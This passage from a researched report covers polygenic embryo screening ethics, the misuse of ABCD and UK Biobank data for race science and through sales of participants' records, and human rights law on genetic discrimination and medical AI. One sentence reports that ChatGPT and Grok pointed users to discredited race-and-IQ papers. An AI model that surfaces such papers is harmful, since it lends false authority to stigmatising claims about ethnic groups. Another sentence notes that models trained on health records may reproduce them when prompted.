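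Haining and colleagues see a much stronger case for restriction when a fertile couple uses IVF only to have embryos scored. The woman takes hormones and has her eggs removed under anaesthetic, and both she and the child face the medical risks of IVF, for a benefit that may be small.

The health argument for ranking embryos is that, if the scores work, fewer people will have diabetes, breast cancer or schizophrenia. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that paying $3,250 to cut the risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 percentage points amounts to paying about $27,000 per case avoided, which most patients would think cheap. If failed transfers and weaker scores reduced the benefit to four points, the figure would be about $81,000. Some parents would still pay that, especially as the same screening report covers other diseases.

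ASRM replies that a choice is autonomous only if the information behind it is sound. Companies quote relative risks, and patients may take a low score as a promise of health. This is a good argument for honest figures and independent counselling, but a weaker one for a ban, since doctors routinely explain uncertain risks to patients. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026), Martschenko and Trejo call for strict regulation but admit that it is difficult to justify denying the technology to parents who have Crohn's disease or schizophrenia.

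### The disability-rights objection

Disability advocates such as Adrienne Asch and Marsha Saxton object that selection rejects a possible child because of a single trait and sends disabled people a hurtful message. When clinics and companies organise selection and decide which conditions to test for, that message becomes a public judgement that disabled people have to live with.

Polygenic screening changes this argument in two ways. It estimates risk and does not diagnose disability, so parents who choose an embryo with a 6 per cent risk of schizophrenia over one with an 8 per cent risk are not rejecting an embryo because it will be ill. But it also ranks every embryo, and for far more conditions. ASRM warns that choosing which diseases to include in a panel can create a hierarchy of diseases. A combined health score goes further, because the company has to decide how much a risk of depression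 or diabetes should lower an embryo's score.

A common reply is that preventing a condition does not insult the people who have it. Women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and few people see this as contempt for wheelchair users. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that if stigma were a reason to reject embryo screening, it would be a reason to reject all medical treatment. The comparison is incomplete because folic acid protects whichever child is born, while selection replaces one possible child with another. Someone with type 1 diabetes can welcome a cure and still object to a service that treats people like them as the ones to avoid.

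Parents choose embryos for too many different reasons for the choice to express a single view. A mother with schizophrenia who picks the embryo with the lowest risk knows what the illness is like and may simply want to spare her child from it. The objection has more force against companies and health services, because they decide what to screen for, write the advertisements and can be asked to justify both. They could, for example, have disabled people help write the descriptions that parents read.

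The objection also has a practical form, which is that research funding and medical expertise may decline if fewer people have a condition. At present this effect would be tiny. IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of births in the United States, so even if every IVF patient used screening and cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, new cases would fall by about 1 per cent or less. Stigma does not depend on how many people use screening, because advertisements for it reach far more people than the service does.

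### Who can pay, and who feels they must

An IVF cycle in the United States costs about $15,000 or more before any polygenic testing, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover it. Martschenko and Trejo fear that as polygenic scores improve, social inequalities between rich and poor could become biological ones. The blog responds that new technologies usually start expensive and become cheap. The cost of sequencing a genome, for example, fell from about $100 million in 2000 to about $100. But the blog acknowledges that the price of IVF has barely fallen in 25 years, and even cheaper IVF would still require hormones and surgery.

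Critics who make this argument must be careful if they also doubt the scores' accuracy. If the scores hardly work, the poor lose little by going without them, and Haining and colleagues question whether the state should subsidise access to an unproven service. If they work well, access matters, but a ban would also allow illness that selection could have prevented. Martschenko and Trejo avoid this dilemma by pointing to what people believe about the scores. Whether or not the scores are accurate, parents may expect more of a selected child, and others may treat unselected children as inferior.

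Companies also have reason to make parents feel that screening is part of responsible parenthood. Nucleus advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that such companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Haining and colleagues discuss a similar worry that parents in a highly competitive society may buy tests they do not really want. ASRM adds that parents may feel guilty if they transfer an embryo with a poor score, and that a younger sibling may seem like the family's second choice.

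A couple can decline the test, and many parents would feel worse if they learned later that they could have lowered a serious risk. This defence is convincing for a couple with a strong family history, but less so for a couple with three embryos and no family history who have seen an advertisement promising a better child. The HFEA's scientific advisers warn that these parents may lower their chance of having a baby if they discard healthy embryos because of their scores. Ranking the embryos without discarding any avoids most of that loss, provided the clinic still considers which are most likely to implant.

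### Whether "eugenics" is the right word

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the term to a company that lets parents select the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Others reserve it for state coercion, although eugenicists also promoted voluntary schemes.

If eugenics requires the aim of improving a population, whether choosing an embryo is eugenic depends on who is choosing and why. A couple who choose the embryo with the lowest risk of schizophrenia because one of them has the illness are thinking of their own child. Calling them eugenicists would misdescribe their purpose and, given the word's history, accuse them of something much worse.

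Some supporters of embryo selection have population-wide benefits in mind. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that it could close half the IQ gap between poor and middle-income countries. It also argues that public health systems would save so much money that "the government should be begging people to select embryos". A state programme with those aims would fit the definition of eugenics even if it were voluntary, and it would revive the old argument that better breeding saves public money. Its supporters could fairly answer that a person who avoids diabetes also benefits, unlike the people whom American states sterilised.

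Companies that rank embryos sell to individual parents and do not aim to change the population. Their effect on it is negligible because so few births result from IVF. But a single score for health or intelligence gives all their customers the same idea of a better child. If screening became common, parents' separate choices could shift the population in one direction, as Troy Duster feared.

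## Misuse and contested use of biobank data

The scores that companies use to rank embryos rest largely on the DNA and health records of research volunteers. The same data that help one researcher find a cause of heart disease may help another argue for a hierarchy of races. Removing names does little to prevent this, because the harm falls on groups. The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* describes the case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave DNA for diabetes research in the early 1990s. Scientists later used the DNA to study subjects the tribe considered taboo, which hurt the community even without a privacy breach.

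### From a brain study to race science

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study began in 2015 and has followed more than 11,000 American children with brain scans, clinical tests and DNA samples. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, funds the study and controls access to its data. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), published in the New York Times, traces how the data reached ineligible people.

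The case began with an older project, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, which collected similar data from about 9,500 children. NIH releases such data only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions authorise the request. In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data to study differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. A month earlier John Fuerst, a graduate student, had told him by email that this topic would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, suggested disguising further requests in ordinary medical terms. The emails emerged in a lawsuit Pesta later brought against his university. He denies misleading NIH.

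NIH approved the request, and Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Without permission, Pesta also sent the children's genetic data to a foreign DNA laboratory to predict their skin colour. In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and another blogger, Jordan Lasker, published a paper in a journal that Pesta edited. The paper, which had nothing to do with sex differences, claimed that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes.

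A month later, NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. NIH did not answer McIntire's question about why. In 2021 it accused Pesta of misconduct and suspended his access to its repositories for three years, its most severe penalty up to then. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. A federal judge ruled that the university fired him for mishandling restricted data, not for his conclusions, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2025.

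Pesta had published nothing from the ABCD data when NIH suspended him, but his collaborators continued to use it. Bird and Carlson report that the university concluded Fuerst had kept an unauthorised copy of the data. In NIH's records, Bird and Carlson found no approved request for it from him or his co-authors. McIntire counts at least 16 papers based on the children's data. Some rank ethnic groups by IQ, and others suggest that Black Americans earn less because they are less intelligent.

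People with much larger audiences drew on the papers. A post on X by Lasker about race and brain size, with a chart that cited the ABCD Study, had 670,000 views. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot on X, have cited some of the papers when users asked about race and intelligence. Grok directed users to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026 alone. A user who sees a link to a paper based on a respected federal study may not realise that mainstream geneticists reject the paper.

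The ABCD Study's leaders learned of the papers from a researcher who had seen posts about them, and decided not to tell the families. The study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, written after McIntire's article appeared, explains that they wanted to spare families distress and avoid drawing attention to the claims. Parents and participants told McIntire that they should have heard from the study first. The leaders' reasoning made sense while few people had seen the papers, but no longer did after posts based on them had reached hundreds of thousands. Their silence also meant families kept giving data without knowing about a risk that had already materialised.

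### Why the inference from ancestry to intelligence fails

Most of the papers estimate each child's share of European ancestry from DNA and then test whether that share predicts test scores or brain measurements. In simplified form, the method measures:

apparent effect of ancestry = effect of genes + (effect of environment × difference in environment that accompanies ancestry)

The calculation does not separate genetic effects from environmental ones. Suppose genes contribute nothing, and each step up a scale of family income and schooling adds five points to a child's test score. If children of wholly European ancestry are on average two steps higher than children with none, the calculation will show a ten-point effect of ancestry. Poverty, poor schools and discrimination make such a gap in environment likely in the United States. The method would find an effect of ancestry whether or not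 genes played any part, so finding one is not evidence of a genetic cause.

Researchers can adjust for the environment only as far as they have measured it. The Philadelphia data include the parents' education but not their income or employment. If adjusting for education removed 40 per cent of the environmental difference in the example, ancestry would still appear to account for six points. Bird and Carlson note that researchers who help curate the ABCD data have warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, because the sample is not representative and some measures of social and economic inequality are missing.

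In 2023 Fuerst ranked ethnic groups of American ten-year-olds by IQ, though his sample included only 17 Pacific Islander and 24 Vietnamese children. Chance alone could put two groups that small several IQ points apart. He also created a category called "USA Black" that left out many Black children with white, Hispanic or immigrant family backgrounds.

Other writers compare the average polygenic scores of whole populations instead, although Ding and colleagues' results show how misleading those averages can be.

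Pesta says he wants to find the cause of the IQ gap to improve Black people's lives. Anyone with that aim would need good data on income, schooling and health, which the 2019 paper lacked.

### The lapses NIH knows about

According to government records that McIntire reviewed, NIH's 28 repositories of human genomic data had at least 63 lapses between 2007 and early 2026. In each lapse, NIH released data improperly, researchers used data for unapproved purposes, or data were left vulnerable to theft. In 2024, a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

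NIH approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, so it recorded fewer than one lapse per 1,400 approvals. This low rate is reassuring only if NIH detects most violations. The US Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in April 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads properly and might be missing violations that researchers do not report. Pesta's group was easy to notice because its members published under their own names. But Kirkegaard had pointed out in an email that data were also useful for analyses they would never publish, and that kind of misuse is hard to detect.

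### UK Biobank and its disputed users

Academics and companies anywhere in the world can apply to use UK Biobank's data for health-related research in the public interest. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a 2026 editorial in the BMJ, more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 papers.

In October 2024 the Guardian and the campaign group Hope Not Hate reported that Kirkegaard's organisation, the Human Diversity Foundation, claimed to have the data. Hope Not Hate's *Access to UK Biobank* (2024) quotes a secretly recorded meeting in which a colleague of Kirkegaard said he had downloaded the data and was working on the IQ results. In another recording, Kirkegaard said academics pass such data to the group "under the table".

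UK Biobank denied this. It said that it had never approved any of the people named, that a search of the internet and dark web had found nothing, and that the recording mentioned a file type it does not use. It thought the group probably had summary statistics, which anyone can download and which contain no individual records. It added that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while he was still trying to get it.

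Neither side has proved its case. The man in the recording described a column of seven-digit participant numbers. Summary statistics do not contain such a column, but he could have read about it in published research code. UK Biobank never approved the group, but the group could have obtained a copy of the data from an approved researcher, because until 2024 UK Biobank allowed tens of thousands of researchers to download participants' data.

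A more awkward case for UK Biobank involved Heliospect Genomics, a company it had approved and gave access to in June 2023. The company's founder also created a service that predicts the IQ of embryos. UK Biobank said the company had obtained the data in the approved manner for embryo screening in the United States, which was "entirely consistent" with its conditions. Hope Not Hate objects that polygenic embryo screening is unlawful in Britain, where the volunteers live.

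Lowering disease risk in children is a health purpose, so UK Biobank's decision has a basis in its rules. But the consent form referred to preventing, diagnosing and treating illness, which does not include predicting IQ. The volunteers also took a short reasoning test, so data they gave for health research can readily be used to predict IQ.

The Observer reported in 2023 that insurers had also used UK Biobank data for research. An insurer cannot look up an individual participant because the files contain no names. But it could use participants' records to learn how to predict illness, and then charge other people more. New EU rules forbid this use of health data. Participants may object to contributing to it even if their own premiums never change. After the Observer's report, 31 people withdrew from UK Biobank.

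### Participants' data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous email warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese website for second-hand goods. UK Biobank staff examined more than 160 listings. Most advertised help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records, including one that described data on all 500,000 participants. An oversight committee set up by the board investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published its report in June.

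In two cases, the hospitals said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. One user was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The committee could not fully explain the third listing. It believes that nobody bought the data, but says it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and had little chance to verify this.

Since 2024, most researchers have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's own platform, which blocks downloads of the original files. They could still download their results, and no one checked whether these files contained individual records. The committee believes the sellers altered the data and exported them this way. Weeks earlier, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), a briefing by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, had pointed out that the platform seemed to have no output checks.

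Older copies are a larger problem, because around 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted data after their projects ended. Researchers have repeatedly uploaded data to the code-sharing site GitHub by accident, and the BMJ editorial reports at least 80 legal notices to remove the uploads.

The committee made nine recommendations, including output checks, audits of deletion and a dedicated security team. It was frank about failures, although all five members already held posts on UK Biobank committees. It also criticised the delay in telling participants. The government announced the incident in Parliament on 23 April, and the last letters to participants went out two weeks later. The committee found that participants were angriest about hearing the news from the media first.

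UK Biobank closed the platform on the day of the announcement. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from its chief executive, set out plans for a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads. The platform was still closed in November, when Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an outside security firm had approved it but that UK Biobank was waiting for consent from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

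### What each safeguard would have stopped

| Safeguard | Race-science papers | Data offered for sale | Embryo-screening company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No, Pesta was a real professor | Perhaps, if repeated at each login | No |
| Purpose review | No, he gave a false purpose | No, the projects were genuine | Only with narrower rules |
| Analysis without download | Would have prevented the copying, but not every paper | Yes, with output checks | No |
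| Ban on stigmatising research | No, but it gave grounds for refusal | No | No |
| Notice to participants | Only later misuse | No | Would have let people object |

Identity checks would have caught the researcher who faked an American affiliation. They are weaker against borrowed accounts, because a colleague who lends a password can usually pass on a login code too.

A review of purpose works only if applicants tell the truth or someone checks afterwards. NIH could have refused Pesta the ABCD data by looking at its own open investigation. According to the ABCD Study's letter, NIH's new platform for these data excludes anyone with previous misuse or misconduct. That rule might have allowed him access, since NIH had not yet reached a finding when he applied. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that approval before access is not enough and that oversight should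 continue for as long as anyone uses the data.

Letting researchers analyse the data but not download it would have made the most difference. Fuerst could not have kept a copy, and Pesta could not have sent children's DNA abroad. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls this the most important change at UK Biobank, because the old system depended on trust. But a table that ranks ethnic groups by IQ contains no individual's data, so it would pass a privacy check. Output checks also have to cover AI models. UK Biobank's committee warns that users may be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records, in which case exporting the model could export the data too.

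A ban on stigmatising research had some effect on Pesta's group. They believed that NIH would reject their real topic, so they hid it in their application, and a false application is easier to punish than an offensive conclusion. UK Biobank still prohibits "race science". By contrast, NIH changed its guidelines for one large genetic database in early 2025, so that the description of stigmatising research no longer mentions skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity.

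Telling participants what happened to their data lets them decide whether to keep contributing, though it cannot bring back a copied file. Few seem to withdraw as a result. UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 people about the listings, and by 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, or about one in 2,700. ABCD families might react more strongly to racist papers about their children, though they found out anyway. The Petrie-Flom Center's article proposes stricter protection for children's DNA, with clear rules on when to inform families of misuse.

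None of these safeguards covers data that are already public. Bird and Carlson describe how race-science writers combine open databases of genetic variants with published study results, neither of which they need permission to use. Penalties are also weak, since a ban on future access has little effect on someone who was never eligible and already has a copy. Bird and Carlson suggest that the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates scientific misconduct, should also cover serious misuse of data.

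### Open data and the vetting of conclusions

Access to these data has produced far more good research than bad. The ABCD Study reports more than 1,700 peer-reviewed papers, about 100 times as many as McIntire attributes to Pesta's circle. Wide access also helps researchers expose bias, as Ding and colleagues did with UK Biobank data.

Restrictions also burden researchers and biobanks. When UK Biobank closed its platform, researchers reported that the closure delayed funded projects and threatened thesis deadlines. UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate most of the work in 2027. These burdens are a reason to build secure platforms well, but only a weak reason to return to downloads.

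Vetting what researchers may conclude is harder to defend. Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2024 article that a liberal society should support the search for truth, however uncomfortable. He compared NIH's discouragement of stigmatising research to the persecution of Galileo. His worry has some substance, because "stigmatising" is vague. A cautious official could use it to block a study of why a kidney disease is more common in people of West African descent, even though the study might lead to a treatment.

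The comparison of Pesta with Galileo fails in one respect. Pesta's work, unlike Galileo's, relied on children's DNA, which families had given for research on health and development. A scientist's freedom to argue a theory does not include a right to data given for another purpose. Pesta lost his job for how he obtained and handled the data, and he remains free to publish his opinions.

A data holder can protect participants without judging conclusions in advance by checking whether a project fits what participants agreed to and whether the data can answer its question. A plan to separate genetic from social causes of test scores using data with no record of family income fails the second check, whichever result the applicant hopes for. Reviewers could still apply that check more harshly to topics they dislike, so applicants should get written reasons and a chance to appeal.

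## What human rights law forbids and requires

Biobank safeguards depend largely on conditions that the data holders write themselves, and UK Biobank's allowed an embryo-screening company to use volunteers' data. Under human rights law, a person's claims do not depend on the terms set by a hospital, insurer or biobank. Treaties bind the states that ratify them. Those states must respect people's rights in public services and protect them from violations by private companies. International declarations set out shared commitments but are not legally binding.

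### Bans on eugenics and genetic discrimination

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits "eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons". Article 21 bans discrimination on many grounds, including genetic features, ethnic origin and disability. The Charter has been binding since 2009. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* explains that the ban on discrimination applies to EU institutions, and to member states only when they implement EU law. Because EU law regulates AI medical devices, a hospital's use of one is easier to challenge under the Charter than a national policy on IVF. The Charter stopped being part of British law after Brexit.

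The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, set out the most detailed rules in its *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention. Article 11 prohibits any form of discrimination against a person because of their "genetic heritage". According to the *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), the ban covers only unfair discrimination, so a health service may still give extra help to people at a genetic disadvantage.

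Article 12 allows predictive genetic tests only for health purposes or health research, and only with genetic counselling. The person's consent does not lift this restriction. An insurer may not make a policy depend on a test or turn away someone who declines one. An employer may offer a test only to protect the worker's own health, for instance if a workplace chemical is dangerous to people with a certain genetic variant. The secret tests at Burlington Northern Santa Fe would have broken this rule if it had applied in the United States.

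Article 12 restricts testing but does not settle what an insurer may do with a result the applicant already has. That depends on Article 11 and on whether charging a BRCA carrier a higher premium is unfair, an old dispute between actuarial fairness and solidarity. In 2016 the Council of Europe's ministers issued a non-binding recommendation that insurers should not use existing predictive results unless national law specifically allows it.

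It is also unclear how far Article 12 covers AI. The explanatory report describes genetic testing as a medical examination that analyses a person's genetic heritage "directly or indirectly". A court might apply that description to a model that infers a BRCA variant from a woman's early breast scans. The description would be much harder to apply to a model such as Delphi-2M, which predicts illness from past diagnoses without looking for a genetic cause.

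Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and never with the aim of changing the genome of descendants. Article 14 forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex.

These articles do not clearly cover ranking embryos by polygenic score. Article 13 covers changing a genome but not choosing between embryos, and Article 14 covers only the choice of sex. Article 12 covers tests for disease and, according to the explanatory report, does not limit testing embryos for serious diseases. A score for height or IQ is not a test for disease, so on a literal reading Article 12 does not apply to it. Parents in a country bound by the Convention therefore may not choose to have a daughter, but the Convention has no explicit rule against choosing the embryo with the highest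 predicted IQ.

The Convention's drafters were mainly worried about genetic modification. Their report describes the "ultimate fear" as deliberate genetic changes to produce people with required qualities. Polygenic embryo screening reached the market 22 years later. The Convention lets countries adopt stricter rules. Britain, which has not joined it, limits embryo testing to listed medical purposes.

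### Duties to provide fair care

Article 3 of the Oviedo Convention requires states to take appropriate measures towards "equitable access to health care of appropriate quality", given health needs and available resources. The explanatory report defines equitable access as, above all, the absence of unjustified discrimination. According to the report, the article is meant to influence social policy and does not give patients a right to sue.

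The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health (Article 12) and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress (Article 15). States may fulfil these rights gradually, as their resources allow, but the ban on discrimination in Article 2 applies immediately. A government therefore does not have to pay for polygenic scores, but if it does, it has to consider which patients the scores work for.

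The right to benefit from science supports wider recruitment into genetic studies, since a score that works only for Europeans gives other people little benefit. It also supports researchers' access to biobanks, so governments cannot assume that every restriction on data advances human rights.

*Non-Discrimination and Equitable Access to Health Care*, part of the Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights, applies these duties to medical AI. It warns that models trained mainly on some populations may misdiagnose others or underestimate how ill they are. It also lists problems unrelated to a model's accuracy, such as a health service introducing AI only in some regions or offering an app that blind or elderly patients cannot use.

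The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) responds most directly to the history of eugenics. Article 23 protects disabled people's right to keep their fertility on an equal basis with others. Article 25 requires that they receive care of the same range, quality and standard as other people. It also bans discrimination in health insurance, and in life insurance where national law permits such insurance. In 2018 the committee that monitors the treaty wrote that people predisposed to a future disability can also face discrimination because of disability. On that reading, the treaty protects a healthy woman with a BRCA variant, and perhaps someone with a high polygenic score, although the committee's interpretations do not bind courts.

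UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has adopted two relevant declarations. The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) rejects discrimination based on genetic characteristics and states that nobody should be reduced to them. The International Declaration on Human Genetic Data (2003) calls for every effort to prevent uses that stigmatise a person, family, group or community. It also calls for particular attention to population studies and behavioural genetics, and how people interpret them. The papers that used American children's DNA to rank ethnic groups by IQ are studies of this kind, but the declaration provides no way to complain about them.

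Independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council have applied existing rights to AI. Gerard Quinn, then the expert on disability, reported in 2022 on how AI can disadvantage disabled people, and called for developers to consult them. Tlaleng Mofokeng, the expert on health, warned in 2023 that digital technology could deepen existing inequalities in care. In 2024 Ashwini K.P., the expert on racism, criticised the assumption that technology is neutral. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, an earlier UN expert on racism concluded that governments must ban discrimination by AI and also look at its structural causes. These reports can influence courts and governments but are not binding.

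### The AI treaty is not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure that AI systems respect existing human rights from design to retirement, but it does not create new rights. States must assess and reduce risks, let people challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and take account of the needs of disabled people and children.

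By mid-2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Signing does not make the treaty binding, and few signatories have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no other ratifications.

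The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. It still needs three more, and at least two must come from member countries because the EU counts towards the five but is not a member. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if three more countries ratified it in December 2026, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027.

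The treaty's protection against private companies will also vary. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but may choose between applying the treaty's obligations to them and taking other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it to address the risks from American companies that rank embryos.

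In November 2024, the committee that drafted the treaty adopted a method for assessing risks, called HUDERIA. Nobody has to use it, but it shows how a health service could turn general rights into specific tasks. For a breast screening algorithm, the four parts would work roughly as follows:

1. In the context analysis, the service records what the algorithm decides, whom it affects and which rights are at stake. It can stop here if the risks are clearly small.
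2. It consults the people affected, including women from groups that are scarce in the training data.
3. It assesses each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. A missed cancer is serious and often irreversible, while an unnecessary scan usually is neither.
4. It draws up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms and to give patients a remedy, and repeats the assessment when the algorithm or its use changes.

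The method relies on the service to rate the risks honestly, but an organisation that wants to use an algorithm has a reason to understate them.

### Who can enforce these rules

| Instrument | Binds | What an individual can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Rely on it in national courts, which can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice |
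| Oviedo Convention | 31 countries as of November 2025 | Sue in national courts if national law allows it |
| European Convention on Human Rights | All 46 members of the Council of Europe | Apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying national courts |
| UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Most countries, but not the United States | Complain to a UN committee, if the country accepts such complaints |
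| UN disability convention | Most countries and the EU, but not the United States | Complain to a UN committee, if the country accepts such complaints |
| UNESCO declarations | Nobody | Nothing |
| Framework Convention on AI | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

Some large countries have not joined the Oviedo Convention. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that Britain and Germany never signed it, and that Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed but did not ratify. Countries that join can also opt out of particular provisions if an existing law conflicts with them. Armenia, which ratified in October 2025, does not apply the ban on sex selection, because its law allows parents with three children of the same sex to choose the sex of the next.

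States that ratify the Oviedo Convention must provide judicial protection at short notice, fair compensation and suitable penalties. But nobody can take a country to an international court for breaking it. The European Court of Human Rights may only give advisory opinions on the Convention, at the request of a government or the Convention's committee. The committee made its first request in 2019, about the involuntary treatment of psychiatric patients. The court refused to answer in 2021 because it considered the questions outside its powers.

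In practice, people rely less on the Oviedo Convention than on the older European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights can enforce. In 2000, a Slovak hospital sterilised a Roma woman, known as V.C., during childbirth. Staff asked her to sign a consent form while she was in labour, and her records noted her Roma origin. In 2011 the court ruled that Slovakia had subjected her to degrading treatment and violated her private life, and awarded her €31,000. It referred to the Oviedo Convention's rules on consent, but declined to rule separately on whether the hospital had discriminated against her because she was Roma.

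Unlike V.C., a patient to whom an algorithm gives too low a risk score usually does not know what has happened. Chatham House points out that people normally discover discrimination by comparing their treatment with someone else's, which is hard when AI makes a different decision for each person. A woman who is not invited early to screening cannot see that another woman with the same medical history was. This is a good reason to let regulators and patient groups bring cases, instead of leaving enforcement to individuals.

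### When a worse result for one group is lawful

A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is still lawful if whoever applies it can justify it. The justification has to pass four tests:

- The rule must have a legitimate aim.
- It must be suitable, which means that it actually helps to achieve the aim.
- It must be necessary, which means that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim about as well.
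- It must be proportionate, so that the benefit outweighs the remaining harm.

These tests matter even for the Oviedo Convention's ban on genetic discrimination, which allows no exceptions for public health or the rights of others. The ban covers only unfair discrimination, so a state can still argue that a difference in treatment is fair.

The invented clinic described earlier serves two groups of 10,000 people and uses one cut-off for everyone. It finds 500 of the 1,000 future patients in group A but only 274 of the 1,000 in group B. If group B consists mainly of people from one ethnic minority, the clinic has to justify its rule, because the rule puts them at a disadvantage even though it is neutral.

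Its aim is legitimate, since early detection saves lives and nobody can scan the whole population. Saving money would not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice does not accept cost alone as a justification for discrimination.

The clinic can judge suitability by comparing the score with random selection. Using the score, it scans 1,702 people in group B and finds 274 future patients. It would have found about 170 if it had picked the same number of people at random. The score therefore helps in group B, though much less than in group A, where the clinic finds 500 future patients instead of the 193 it would have found at random. A score that did no better than chance in group B would fail the suitability test, however well it worked in group A.

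For necessity, the clinic has to compare its rule with the alternatives.

| Rule | Future patients found in A | Future patients found in B | Total people scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 500 | 274 | 3,630 |
| Different cut-offs, same number of scans | 368 | 368 | 3,630 |
| Lower cut-off for group B only | 500 | 500 | 5,529 |
| New score that works as well in B as in A | 500 | 500 | 3,856 |

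If the new score in the last row already exists, the clinic will struggle to defend the old one, because switching could find 226 more future patients in group B with only 226 extra scans. If nobody has developed such a score, the choice is harder. Lowering the cut-off for group B finds the same 226 people but requires 1,899 extra scans, or about eight for each additional patient. Keeping the number of scans fixed and reallocating some from group A to group B finds 94 more future patients in group B but 132 fewer in group A, so 38 fewer people overall get early treatment.

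Proportionality then depends on the disease and the follow-up test. If the disease is deadly but curable when found early, and the test is a cheap and safe scan, finding one more patient easily justifies eight scans. A court could reasonably expect the clinic to lower the cut-off. If the test is an invasive biopsy, a lower cut-off would expose many more healthy people in group B to its risks. The clinic would then have a better case for keeping a single cut-off for a limited time, as long as it told patients in group B about the lower accuracy and worked on a better score. Its case would weaken each year if it did nothing about the lower accuracy.

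A cut-off based on ethnicity could itself be direct race discrimination. The clinic could instead adjust the cut-off to the score's accuracy for each person, which Ding and colleagues showed how to estimate from genetic distance. Some legal risk would remain, because genetic distance can be a proxy for ethnic origin. But the explanatory report accepts measures that help people at a genetic disadvantage, which supports this kind of adjustment.

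The clinic cannot make any of these arguments without knowing how many future patients it misses in each group, so it has to collect data on ethnicity or genetic ancestry.

### Too vague for engineers?

An engineer could object that the four tests do not specify how large a gap is acceptable or which measure of fairness to use. In the example, equal treatment could mean finding the same share of future patients in both groups, which requires a lower cut-off for group B, or inviting people at the same absolute risk, which requires a higher one.

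Chatham House replies that the alternative, ethical principles for AI, is even vaguer. Companies and governments have published many sets of these principles, and their publishers can each define "fairness" as they like. Human rights law has established tests, courts that apply them and decades of judgments. Under that law, once a patient has shown that a rule disadvantages a protected group, the clinic has to justify the rule, and stating good intentions is not enough.

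Chatham House accepts that courts may need more standardised numerical thresholds. Under the four-fifths rule for employment in the United States, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The clinic passes this test because it scans 17.0 per cent of group B and 19.3 per cent of group A, a ratio of 88 per cent. But the share of future patients it finds in group B is only 55 per cent of the share it finds in group A. A threshold helps only after someone has decided which rate matters to patients, which here is the share of future patients found.

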